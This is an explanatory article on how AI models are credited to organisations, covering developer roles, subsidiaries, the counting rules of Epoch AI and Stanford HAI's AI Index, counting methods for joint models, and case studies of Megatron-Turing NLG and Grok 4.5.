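# Which organisation developed an AI model? Attribution across joint releases, subsidiaries and compute partnerships

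## What does it mean to say that an organisation developed a model?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the program produces useful text, images or other output. People usually speak of a model as one organisation's. For example, they say that GPT-5 is OpenAI's and Kimi K2 is Moonshot AI's. Attribution means recording that link for a purpose, such as a count of models by country, a safety grade or a legal duty. The organisation is usually called the developer, a word that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses to mean the organisation that originally creates and trains the model.

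The meaning of "developed" is clear when one company designs a model, trains it on its own machines and sells it under its own name, but many models don't fit that description. Cursor, an American coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, and has worked with SpaceX on the Grok models since SpaceX bought it in August 2026, as Faisal reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026). A model can also involve many organisations. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 onwards, and found about 9,700 distinct actors with ties of supply, investment, ownership or partnership. Most of these actors presumably never trained a large model, but many contributed something to one.

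### How a large model comes to exist

Researchers first settle the architecture (how the layers of the program fit together), the size and the training method. Then people collect, clean and filter the data, which takes a great deal of labour, and outside firms do some of it. Cen and colleagues' dataset lists Scale AI as a supplier of data work to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Hardly anyone would call Scale AI the developer of those companies' models, so the ordinary use of "developer" leaves out some real contributions.

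Next comes pretraining, in which the model learns broad patterns from billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the computing work, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Some developers own the chips and others rent them. Pretraining produces a base model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why smaller organisations start from a base model that someone else has paid for.

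Further training, or post-training, adapts the base model to a particular use. It needs less compute than pretraining but a lot of labour. Developers may show the model worked examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. They may also use distillation, which means training the model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has then contributed to the result, perhaps without agreeing to it.

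A company can release a model by keeping the weights private and letting customers send requests over the internet, or by publishing the weights. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes open weights as public for download. Anyone with suitable machines can then run the model and train it further, subject to the licence. The last step is hosting, the daily work of running the model for its users, often inside a larger product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The host need not be the company that trained the model. For example, OpenAI also offers its models through the cloud business of Google, a direct competitor.

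Bengio and colleagues note that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. That small remark is where the trouble with "developer" starts.

### Eight roles inside one word

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a product with contributions from at least four participants. Four are enough to show why attribution is difficult. The example here is Heron, an invented model that answers questions from telephone customers.

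Norwick, an English university, pretrained a general base model and published its weights. Tarn, a Canadian start-up, designed Heron and made it by training Norwick's model further. Gantry, an American cloud company, supplied the computers, paid Tarn's costs in return for a fifth of its shares, and now hosts the model. Halden, a Danish telecoms group, ordered Heron from Tarn, holds the rights to the finished weights under their contract, and sells the model across Europe as Halden Heron.

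| Role | What it consists of | Who did it for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | Choosing the architecture, data and training method | Tarn, within limits that Norwick's base model set |
| Training | Running the computation that sets the weights | Tarn, after Norwick's earlier run |
| Supplying the base model | Providing trained weights to start from | Norwick |
| Supplying computers | Providing the chips and data centres | Gantry |
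| Funding | Paying for the work | Gantry |
| Owning the rights | Controlling, by law or contract, who may use the weights | Halden |
| Naming | Putting a name or trademark on the release | Halden |
| Answering in law | Carrying the duties that a statute attaches to the model | Depends on the statute; in the EU, probably Halden |

A machine-learning engineer would say that Heron is Tarn's model, while a customer or Halden's lawyers would say it is Halden's. Norwick's researchers could correctly point out that Heron's knowledge of language came almost entirely from their work. Gantry has the weakest claim to have "developed" Heron in the ordinary sense of the word, though Heron would not exist without Gantry's money and machines. None of these people is mistaken, because they are answering different questions that are worded the same way.

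Even "who trained it?" can have more than one answer. Suppose Norwick's pretraining took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Tarn's further training took 3 × 10²³. Tarn then did about 3 per cent of the computing, but all of the work that makes Heron different from any other copy of Norwick's model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of models, counts pretraining and fine-tuning together in its figure for training compute, but leaves the time spent on a previously published base model out of its figure for training time. An entry for Heron would therefore list compute that was mostly Norwick's but training time that was only Tarn's. There are decent reasons for each choice, but two columns of the same table would count different work as part of training the model.

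One remedy is to record each organisation's role instead of a single name. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, a standard form for describing models on the company's widely used sharing site, has separate lines for who developed the model, who funded it, who shared it, its licence and the base model. This works fairly well for Heron. Gantry would appear under funding, which also covers computational support, and again as cloud provider in the section for estimating carbon emissions. The form has no line for the organisation legally responsible for the model.

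### Parents, subsidiaries and affiliates

So far each of the four organisations has been a single, separate entity, but companies often aren't. A parent company controls another company, its subsidiary, usually through a majority of the votes. "Affiliate" is a broader term. In the text of California's SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a law on the developers of the largest models, it means a person (which includes a company) "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another.

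Suppose Halden now buys the other four fifths of Tarn. Halden becomes the parent and Tarn its subsidiary. Halden's mobile-phone company, which has never worked on an AI model, becomes Tarn's affiliate. Gantry, which owns one fifth of Tarn, would not normally count as an affiliate, because a minority stake seldom gives control.

Some of the answers may change even though Heron was made in the same way. Most of SB 53's obligations fall on developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Heron itself is far too small to be covered, because the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But a start-up that trained a model above that threshold could have very little revenue of its own and still face the full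 set of duties because of its owner's revenue.

The boundaries between organisations are also unclear. Cen and colleagues concede that there is no standard definition of an organisation, so nobody can completely remove duplicates from data like theirs. Google DeepMind, for example, is a laboratory inside Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Someone studying research laboratories would keep DeepMind separate from Google's cloud business, while someone studying market power would probably merge them. Cen and colleagues merged them for their own analysis but left the published data unmerged so that other users could choose.

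### Who needs the answer

Statisticians need a rule they can apply consistently to thousands of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. It ties a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author affiliated with an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. If two Norwick researchers signed Tarn's paper on Heron, the model would be British and Canadian. It would not be American or Danish, because Gantry's spending and the name on the product don't affect the count. That result is sensible for a study of where research talent works, but it would be close to useless for a study of who profits from AI.

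Safety evaluators grade companies, so they need to know which organisation could have tested the model better or held it back. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025. Each framework covers what its own company does. If Tarn had a framework and Halden didn't, an evaluator would have to decide before scoring whether Heron's grade should reflect Tarn's promises, even though Halden decides who gets the model.

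Assigning blame for actual harm raises the same difficulty. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to US investors. The study had an AI model assign roles using the definitions in the EU AI Act, rather than take them from existing incident databases, one of which lists the hackers who exploited a Meta system as its "deployers" alongside Meta. A second model then checked a sample. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided a system and 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it. So a written definition helps a good deal but still leaves room for dispute. The study linked an incident to a parent company only through brands and subsidiaries that the parent owned at the time, which is a sensible precaution because companies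 in the industry often buy one another.

Regulators need someone who can carry out an order. The EU AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of the systems built on them, and deployers, who use those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for this division, which is that preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data works better in the model itself than in each product built on it. If Halden alone had a duty of that kind, it would be responsible for data from Norwick whose contents it may not know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* stresses that no single entity controls the whole chain, so placing every obligation on one party makes it liable for things it doesn't know about. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says that a legal system can cope with the number of roles, and that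 the problem is the unclear boundaries between them. Heron supports this view, since its four organisations are manageable as long as everybody agrees which of them did what.

Buyers mostly want to know where a model came from. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. They warned that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Buyers then can't rely on the model's name to learn where it came from.

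The US government, a very large buyer, has had trouble specifying what it wants to check. The General Services Administration (GSA) handles much federal purchasing. An early draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". By June, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a revised draft told contractors to maximise their use of language models developed, managed and operated by US-incorporated entities free of foreign control. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that GSA issued the clause on 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking.

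The June draft also split the suppliers into four roles, which fit Heron closely. Norwick would be the developer, defined as an entity that "designs, trains, or makes available the foundational model". Gantry would be the operator, which hosts the model, and Halden would be the service provider, which delivers the finished product. Tarn, which engineers would call the developer, would probably count as an integrator because it adapted an existing model for a specific use.

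### Fact, convention and law

Disputes about attribution mix three kinds of question, and evidence that settles one kind may do nothing for the others.

Questions of fact concern who did what, such as whether Tarn started from Norwick's weights or who paid for the chips. These questions have true answers, though outsiders may be unable to find them. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, data volume or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models.

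Questions of convention are about whom to count. Epoch AI treats Google Brain, Google and Google DeepMind as three organisations. Stanford HAI takes its models from Epoch AI's database but lists DeepMind's work under Google. Both have the same facts and neither is wrong, but their counts are not comparable.

Questions of law concern who is legally responsible for the model. The answer depends on the wording of the statute and how courts interpret it, and the parties cannot settle it just by entering a name in a register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a register of AI systems, says that under its scheme, recording a company as the owner of a system does not by itself transfer responsibility for layers that the company cannot control.

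One phrase can raise all three. SB 53 applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a large enough model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes it. If Heron were that large, the contract would show whether Halden had in fact ordered the training run. Whether ordering a run amounts to initiating it is a question of law, and Halden and Tarn would have good reason to disagree about it. A league table of developers could leave Halden out whichever way a court ruled.

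## How do the main datasets choose which organisations to name and count?

Many rankings of AI developers draw on one source, the Epoch AI database, which Stanford HAI uses for its yearly counts. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual for contributors, lists Our World in Data and *The Economist* among the publications that have used the database. A staff member's choice about how to fill in a cell can later appear in a newspaper chart as a fact about a company or a country.

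### Which models get in

An organisation gets credit only for models in the dataset, so the rules for including models affect every count. Epoch AI adds a model if reliable documents show that it exists and matters to machine learning, if it learns from data, and if someone has trained it. These criteria are easy to meet, but most published charts use only the models marked "notable", which made up 1,128 of the 3,731 entries when Epoch AI last updated its guide to the fields.

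A model is notable if it meets any one of six criteria. The first four are more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, and historical significance. The fifth is a training cost above $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is larger. The sixth is a judgement by the staff that the model matters as much as those that qualify in the other ways. Epoch AI's overview of the same database puts the citation threshold at 1,000, so anyone reproducing an old count should first check which threshold the staff used.

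These criteria favour organisations that can pay for large training runs. If the most expensive model so far cost $400 million, for example, a new one needs a $4 million training run to qualify on cost, and few universities can pay for that. A university's model can qualify through citations instead, but 5,000 citations usually take years to accumulate, so the academic count for a recent year will probably rise later. Stanford HAI warns that its yearly totals may not match those in its previous report, because the database keeps gaining new and historic models.

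Epoch AI also aims to add the most prominent releases within days, while less prominent ones can take months. Stanford HAI's 2026 figures come from a snapshot taken on 12 February 2026, which presumably covered OpenAI's autumn releases better than a small laboratory's. Epoch AI says its downloadable file changes daily, so two people who follow the same counting rules can get different totals if they download it in different weeks.

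Developers often release one design in several sizes, or publish several checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). In these cases, the database preferentially includes the version that used the most compute, and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right. OpenAI's 19 notable models in 2025 are those that passed all these filters, and OpenAI may have released many more.

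### Organisation, country and sector

Three fields record the attribution. The table shows how often Epoch AI has been able to fill in each of them, along with two other relevant fields.

| Field | What it holds | Entries filled, out of 3,731 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The organisation or organisations that created the model | 3,656 (98%) |
| Country | The country or countries associated with those organisations | 3,640 (98%) |
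| Organisation category | Industry, academia, a collaboration between them, and so on | 3,629 (97%) |
| Authors | Names of the people who signed the paper | 2,713 (73%) |
| Training compute | FLOP used in training | 1,429 (38%) |

Epoch AI's staff can nearly always name an organisation, though they can estimate the compute for fewer than two models in five. The names they enter may still be wrong. For compute, model size and quantity of data, they mark an entry "Confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. They don't rate their confidence in the organisation, so a reader can't tell whether an attribution was copied from a signed paper or rests on a news article.

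The **Organisation** field accepts several names, which is a strength because a joint model can be listed under all its makers. It doesn't record what each organisation did, or how much, so a partner that supplied one researcher is listed in the same way as the partner that ran the project. For Heron, the invented telephone model, the field would certainly name Tarn. Norwick would more likely appear in a separate field for the base model. Halden ordered Heron and owns it, but the field is defined by who created the model, so Halden would probably not appear at all.

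Papers spell the same employer in different ways, so the names need to be standardised before anyone can count them. Epoch AI's staff periodically review the list and choose the most common form, so "University of California, Berkeley" becomes "UC Berkeley". Under the older Epoch AI guide, a user should be able to find everything made by people at an organisation by selecting one option, so the staff changed "Google Inc" and "Google Research" to "Google".

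Google also shows a problem with the rule. The staff keep Google Brain and Google DeepMind separate from Google because, the current documentation says, they "genuinely are different", even though some of those names come from successive reorganisations of one company. A user who wants all of Google's models has to know this and select every label. The separation makes sense if "organisation" means a laboratory, but then it is harder to see why Google Research, which was also a research division, is counted under Google. The staff may have good reasons for these choices, but the documentation gives only examples, not a test that an outsider could apply to the next company.

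The **Country** field is based on the organisation, not on where individual people worked. The documentation gives the example of Llama 2-70B, which has Meta AI as its organisation and the United States as its country. Staff use the label "Multinational" for an organisation with ties to several countries, such as a volunteer research collective with members on four continents. Anyone charting models by country must then decide whether to count such a model for every country involved, for none of them, or in a separate category. This choice would barely affect the United States' share, but it could matter for a country with only one or two models.

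**Organisation category.** A model counts as industry if its authors work for private companies, as academia if they work for universities, and as an industry–academia collaboration if at least 30 per cent of them come from each side. If ten people had signed the Heron paper, three from Norwick and seven from Tarn, Heron would be a collaboration. With two from Norwick and eight from Tarn, it would not be a collaboration and would presumably count as industry. Any threshold produces cases like this, but 30 per cent is reasonable because it stops a single visiting professor from turning a company's model into a joint one.

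It is less clear how the staff apply the test. According to the documentation, the category is filled in automatically from the organisation field, but that field doesn't record how many authors each organisation had. The authors field wouldn't help much either, because it lists names without employers and is empty for 27 per cent of models. To check a label, a user would have to open the paper and count each organisation's authors. Many commercial models come with a blog post and no paper with named authors, so their category can only come from the organisation's own type.

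### The same data in the AI Index

Epoch AI takes a model's country from the organisation, whereas Stanford HAI goes by the affiliation of even a single author.

The two rules can assign the same model to different countries. If a paper has 40 authors at an American company and one at a French university, the model is both American and French under Stanford HAI's rule. Under Epoch AI's rule, France is included only if Epoch's staff decided that the university was one of the creators. Stanford HAI's rule is also unclear for authors who work abroad for a large company, because "an institution based in that country" could refer to the office where they work or the company's headquarters.

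The published numbers suggest that each model is assigned to the country of its organisation. Stanford HAI credits Google, including DeepMind, with 12 notable models in 2025, but the United Kingdom with only one, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If DeepMind's London laboratory counted as a British institution, a single author there would make a model British, and it is hard to believe that at most one of the 12 had such an author. Many models also have a country but no list of authors, which supports the same conclusion. Most likely, Stanford HAI simply counted Epoch AI's country column and described it loosely in a footnote.

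The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) explains the methods for publications, conference attendance and patents but has no entry for notable models. The meaning of "country" also varies within a single chapter. An ordinary publication belongs to every country where one of its authors has an affiliation. For the 100 most-cited papers, the staff checked the organisations' names and assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters. A patent belongs to the country whose patent office first granted it, so an American company's invention counts as Chinese if China's patent office granted it first.

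Stanford HAI counts DeepMind as part of Google, and credits Google with 191 notable models from 2014 to 2025, compared with 86 for Meta and 59 for OpenAI. If the laboratories were counted separately, Google's models would be spread over several rows and Meta might well come first. Merging can also reduce the number of credits, because a model that Google Brain and DeepMind made together earns two credits when they are separate organisations and one when both are Google. Adding up the separate rows therefore does not give the merged figure.

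### Four ways to count a joint model

After a dataset's compilers name the organisations behind a model, someone still has to decide how much credit each one gets. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have debated this question for decades because papers often have authors from several institutions or countries. Their methods work equally well for models.

Full counting gives every participant one whole credit, while fractional counting divides a single credit among them, usually equally. Waltman and van Eck's *Field-Normalized Citation Impact Indicators and the Choice of an Appropriate Counting Method* explains that if four countries write a paper together, each gets 1 under full counting and 0.25 under fractional counting.

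Lead-organisation counting gives all the credit to the organisation that led the work. The equivalent method for papers assigns credit by corresponding author, the person who handles correspondence about the paper. *Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020) treats this as an extreme form of fractional counting, in which one country gets credit for the whole paper and the others get none. AI models have no exact equivalent of a corresponding author, so a dataset using this method would need its own rule for choosing the leader, such as which organisation contributed the most authors or the most compute.

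Author-share counting divides the credit in proportion to the number of authors from each organisation. It is also a kind of fractional counting, but it can give a major partner more credit than a minor one.

Let n(m) be the number of organisations named on model m, a(m) the number of authors on its paper, and a(o, m) the number of those authors who work for organisation o. An organisation's score is the sum of its credits over all the models it took part in.

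Suppose there are seven models. Organisation A makes four alone and two with B. B, C and D make the last one together. To calculate author shares, suppose each paper by A and B has 16 authors from A and 4 from B, and the three-way paper has 2 from B, 7 from C and 1 from D. Suppose also that the organisation with the most authors counts as the leader.

| Method | Credit to organisation o for model m | A | B | C | D | Total |
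|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Fractional | 1 / n(m) | 5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 7 |
| Lead-organisation | 1 if o led the work, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Author-share | a(o, m) / a(m) | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |

Under fractional counting, A gets 4 × 1 for the models it made alone and 2 × ½ for the two it made with B, a total of 5. B gets 2 × ½ for those two models and ⅓ for one it made with two other organisations, a total of about 1.33.

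A ranks first under every counting method, but B's rank depends on the method. B worked on three of the seven models, more than any organisation except A, so full counting puts it a clear second. It falls just behind C when credit depends on the number of authors, and it gets no credit when only lead organisations count. An organisation that often joins other organisations' projects will always do best under full counting.

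Full counting gives 11 credits for seven models, because each participant in a model gets one credit. Under the other three methods, the credits always add up to the number of models. Percentages can therefore mislead. A has 6 of the 11 full credits (55 per cent) and 5 of the 7 fractional credits (71 per cent), and it took part in 6 of the 7 models (86 per cent). All three figures are arithmetically correct, and any of them could be reported as "A's share".

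#### The argument for fractional counting

Waltman and van Eck recommend fractional counting for studies that compare scientific fields, for a reason to do with averages. They imagine a world with four papers and two countries, called P and Q here. P wrote two of the papers alone, Q wrote one alone, and they wrote the fourth together. Each paper's score is its citations divided by the average for all four. P's own papers score 0.6 and 1.2, Q's scores 0.2, and the joint paper scores 2.0, so the average score is 1.

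Under full counting, P's average is (0.6 + 1.2 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.27 and Q's is (0.2 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.10. Both are above the world average, even though there are no other countries. This happens because the joint paper is also the most cited, and full counting counts it twice. Fractional counting gives it half the weight in each country's average, which lowers P's average to 1.12 and Q's to 0.80.

They call the distortion the full counting bonus. If paper i has a score of cᵢ and comes from mᵢ countries, and there are n papers in all, the bonus is

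Σ mᵢcᵢ / Σ mᵢ − Σ cᵢ / n.

For P and Q, the bonus is 6/5 − 4/4 = 0.20. It is zero if joint papers score the same as the others on average, and negative if they score lower. In practice it is usually positive, and it differs between fields, so a country can look stronger just because it works in a field where joint papers attract more citations.

The same thing would happen to a chart of average training compute per organisation. In the seven-model example, suppose the three-way model used 8 units of compute and each of the other six used 1. The average is 14/7 = 2 units per model. If every developer gets full credit for each model, the average per credit is (4 + 4 + 24) / 11, or about 2.9. Organisations that pool their computers for one very large model would all seem unusually big trainers.

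This is a good argument about averages, but it is weaker for a simple count. If someone asks how many notable models B worked on, the answer is three, not 1.33. Fractional counting suits questions about shares of a total, such as what proportion of the world's notable models came from Europe. Splitting credit equally is also a guess. If B has 4 of the 20 authors on a paper, half the credit is probably too much.

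Author shares divide credit fairly between organisations only if the author list reflects who did the work. Companies differ in whom they allow to be listed as authors, and someone who spent a week on a model can be listed alongside someone who spent a year on it. Author shares can't be calculated for a model without a paper that names its authors.

The choice of counting method can change results a great deal. In *Comparisons of results of publication counting using different methods*, Gauffriau, Larsen and colleagues compared countries' scores using a database of publications from 1981 to 2002. One score fell by 72 per cent when they moved from full to fractional counting, which means that each paper counted in full was worth, on average, little more than a quarter of a paper under fractional counting. They also complain that published studies often don't give enough information about their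 methods, and the same is true of AI statistics today.

### What the method changes in the 2025 figures

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025. Of these, 87 came from industry, 5 from collaborations between industry and academia, 1 from academia and 2 from other sources. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The charts don't show which models were joint, so readers can't calculate exact fractional scores, which split credit for a joint model between its developers. The totals do limit how far those scores could differ from the published counts.

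Under fractional counting, an organisation loses half a credit for each model it shared with one partner. OpenAI would still rank first, since it would need to have shared 14 of its 19 models this way just to fall to Google's 12. Second place is much closer. If Google had shared three models with one partner each and Alibaba had shared none, Google would drop to 10.5, behind Alibaba's 11.

The chart of organisations is also incomplete. Its 20 rows add up to 90 credits, but full counting of 95 models should give at least 100, because each of the five collaborations must include at least one company and one university. The missing credits must belong to organisations with one model each, since some of the rows shown, such as Baidu and Ant Group, have only one. The chart therefore leaves out at least ten organisations with the same score as these two. For example, France, Canada and the United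 Kingdom each have one model in the country chart, but none of the 20 organisations is French, Canadian or British.

The country figures also include some joint work. The American organisations in the chart have 52 credits against 50 American models, and the Chinese ones have 33 against 30, so at least a few models must have had two or more makers in the same country.

Fractional counting would hardly change the American lead. Suppose ten of the models were joint American and Chinese work (an invented figure). Each country would lose five credits, leaving the United States with 45 and China with 25, so the gap would still be 20. Only American work with partners outside China could narrow it. The five other places in the chart, led by South Korea with five models, have nine credits in total. Even if each of the nine came from a different model shared with an American organisation, the United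 States would lose only 4.5 credits.

How an institution's country is defined affects national totals far more than the choice between full and fractional counting. If one author in DeepMind's London offices were enough to make a model British, the United Kingdom's total could rise from 1 to as many as 13, and it would overtake South Korea.

Researchers collaborate across borders much more on papers than on notable models. In Stanford HAI's chart of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, ten countries and territories have 155 credits in total, while in its chart of notable models, seven places have 89 credits for 95 models. A reader used to the first chart may overestimate the double-counting in the second.

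The method makes the most difference for universities. The chart by sector shows only one academic model for 2025, but the chart by organisation shows four credits for Tsinghua University, three for the University of Illinois, and one each for the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Shenzhen research institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, a total of nine. At least three of Tsinghua's four models must therefore be counted in another sector, either as collaborations or as industry models on which its researchers made up less than 30 per cent of the authors.

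Fractional counting would give these universities at most 5 credits. At most one of their nine can come from the purely academic model, and each of the others is worth half a credit or less because the model had at least one partner outside academia. The universities' contribution to the notable models of 2025 is therefore 9 if one counts participation, at most 5 if one counts equal shares, and 1 if one assigns each model to its dominant sector. Someone arguing that universities have been pushed out of AI would cite the 1, and a university promoting its research would cite the 9. The evidence supports the more modest claim that universities still work on some notable models but rarely make one without a company.

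### Labels on Hugging Face and on leaderboards

Sites that distribute or rank models also have to label them, and they usually do it more simply. On Hugging Face, a model's address begins with the name of the account that uploaded it. That name identifies who published the files, but the uploader may not have trained the model.

Stanford HAI's download statistics use figures that Longpre and colleagues compiled in 2025 with Hugging Face's help, covering the 200 most-downloaded models each week. The chart of developers includes Google, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, but also timm, a software library of image models; lllyasviel, the account of one individual; and lmstudio-community, an account that republishes other developers' models in formats suited to a desktop program. If lmstudio-community converts one of Meta's models and a million people download the copy, a count by account credits none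 of those downloads to Meta.

Google and Meta were the main authors at the start of the period but had a fairly small share of downloads by the end, and American models lost ground to those of "unaffiliated" users. Some of this shift must come from development spreading to more people, but some may only reflect more downloads going through intermediaries. Researchers also assigned the country labels themselves, because Hugging Face's public data contains no geographic information.

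Leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes, typically list one organisation beside each model. This makes it easy to compare companies or countries. Stanford HAI, for example, reported that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led China's best by 2.7 per cent. That comparison works only if each model near the top can be assigned to a single country. Composer 2 would be hard to place because Cursor, an American company, built it on a Chinese base model.

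Some rankings name the organisation that runs the machines instead of the model's developer. In a comparison of energy use that Stanford HAI reproduces, Mistral Large 2 appears once with Amazon's cloud service in brackets and once with Microsoft's, although the French company Mistral developed the model. Naming the organisation that runs the machines is more useful when comparing electricity use.

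## How should a model built by several organisations be credited?

Every counting method starts from a list of the organisations behind a model. For a joint model, one that two or more organisations designed or trained together, whoever compiles the list has to read what the partners published and decide how much of it to believe.

Papers list their authors and the authors' employers. Some also include a contribution statement listing who did what. In a model card, the developer describes the model's training, test results and limits. A licence sets the terms of use and usually names the rights holder. Release pages announce the model to customers, and many are written more to promote the model than to document it.

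How much these documents can establish depends on the arrangement. Two firms may train a model together, as may a research consortium of people from dozens of institutions, or a customer may commission a model from a contractor. Sometimes the collaboration consists mainly of a paper whose authors have different employers.

### Two firms training one model

Megatron-Turing NLG is an early and unusually clear case of a jointly built model. Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia announced the language model in October 2021. It had 530 billion weights, making it one of the largest of its time. In a 2022 paper, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues called the work a joint effort between the two companies.

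A model of that size doesn't fit in the memory of a single chip, so the engineers had to divide it. Nvidia's Megatron software split the calculations within each layer among the chips of one machine. Microsoft's DeepSpeed spread successive groups of layers across many machines and ran copies of the whole model on different batches of data. Training took place on Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer. So an outsider can trace the main software and the computers to one company or the other.

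The paper has twenty authors, ten from each company, and their names alternate down the list, which looks like the result of an agreement. The list is good evidence of how the companies wanted to share the credit, but weaker evidence of how they shared the work. Counting authors would give each company half the credit, but outsiders could not check whether that split was right.

### Grok 4.5

The documentation for Grok 4.5, released on 8 July 2026, is much less clear. One partner was SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, which had combined with Elon Musk's company xAI in February. The other was Cursor, the coding company behind the Composer models.

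SpaceX and Cursor began working together in April. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year, and would pay $10 billion for the collaboration if it decided not to buy. Cursor said that a shortage of compute had been holding back its training, and that it would now use xAI's Colossus data centre. SpaceX wanted data in return, and had told investors that Cursor's access to developers' coding requests and design decisions could help improve Grok, according to Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*.

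In May, Cursor told customers in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model from scratch, with "our combined data and training techniques". This was presumably Grok 4.5, though Cursor didn't name it. On 16 June, SpaceX announced that it would go ahead with its purchase of Cursor, and added that SpaceXAI "has been jointly training a model with Cursor" for the past few months (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*).

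Both companies had described the work as shared before Grok 4.5 came out. At the launch, SpaceXAI said it had trained the model alongside Cursor on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. Each company called it "our most intelligent model" and placed it in its own product line. Cursor described it as following Composer 2.5 and as the company's first model built for more than software engineering, while SpaceXAI compared it with Grok 4.3.

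#### Was Cursor a separate company?

Reporters disagreed about Cursor's status on the day Grok 4.5 was released. Axios' *Scoop* called the model SpaceXAI's first release since acquiring Cursor. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) referred to SpaceXAI's "Cursor unit", but said two sentences later that the deal should close in the third quarter. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) made the opposite mistake. It said the companies had not yet revealed whether SpaceX would buy Cursor, although SpaceX had announced three weeks earlier that it would. The Information correctly called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary".

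The purchase closed in August, so two separate companies released Grok 4.5. Someone filling in a database from the Axios story could reasonably have entered SpaceXAI alone, while someone using The Information's story would have entered both companies. Full counting would then give one credit or two, depending on which tense the reporter used.

#### What each company contributed

handyai, in *Model Drop*, a newsletter entry from the day after the launch, noted that SpaceXAI had not published a model card for Grok 4.5, although it had done so for Grok 4 and 4.1. For nearly a week, outsiders had only release pages and news stories.

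SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published on 14 July 2026, opens by presenting a new family of models "from SpaceXAI and Cursor", but a footnote to Cursor's name describes only "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor claims a larger role in its *Introducing Grok 4.5*, saying that it trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI on a mixture that included trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of Cursor's data.

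| Part of the work | SpaceXAI's account | Cursor's account |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Tens of thousands of GB300 chips | Cursor's team would use Colossus |
| Pretraining | Public data, internal data and other data that SpaceXAI has rights to | The companies trained the model jointly, and "we" kept the mix of data broad |
| Data on how developers work | "Supplemental training" | Trillions of tokens |
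| Reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts at a task) | Part of the training, with no organisation named | Engineers set the problems, and AI agents built the practice environments |
| Testing | Some coding results come from Cursor's runs | Cursor ran some of the comparisons itself |
| Name and terms | The Grok name and SpaceXAI's usage policy | Part of Cursor's "first-party model pool" |

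These accounts may be compatible, since "supplemental" could describe when the data was added rather than how much there was. Trillions of tokens is a lot, given that Apertus, a large Swiss model released in 2025, used about 15 trillion in its entire pretraining. But neither company has published the total for Grok 4.5, so outsiders can't work out Cursor's share.

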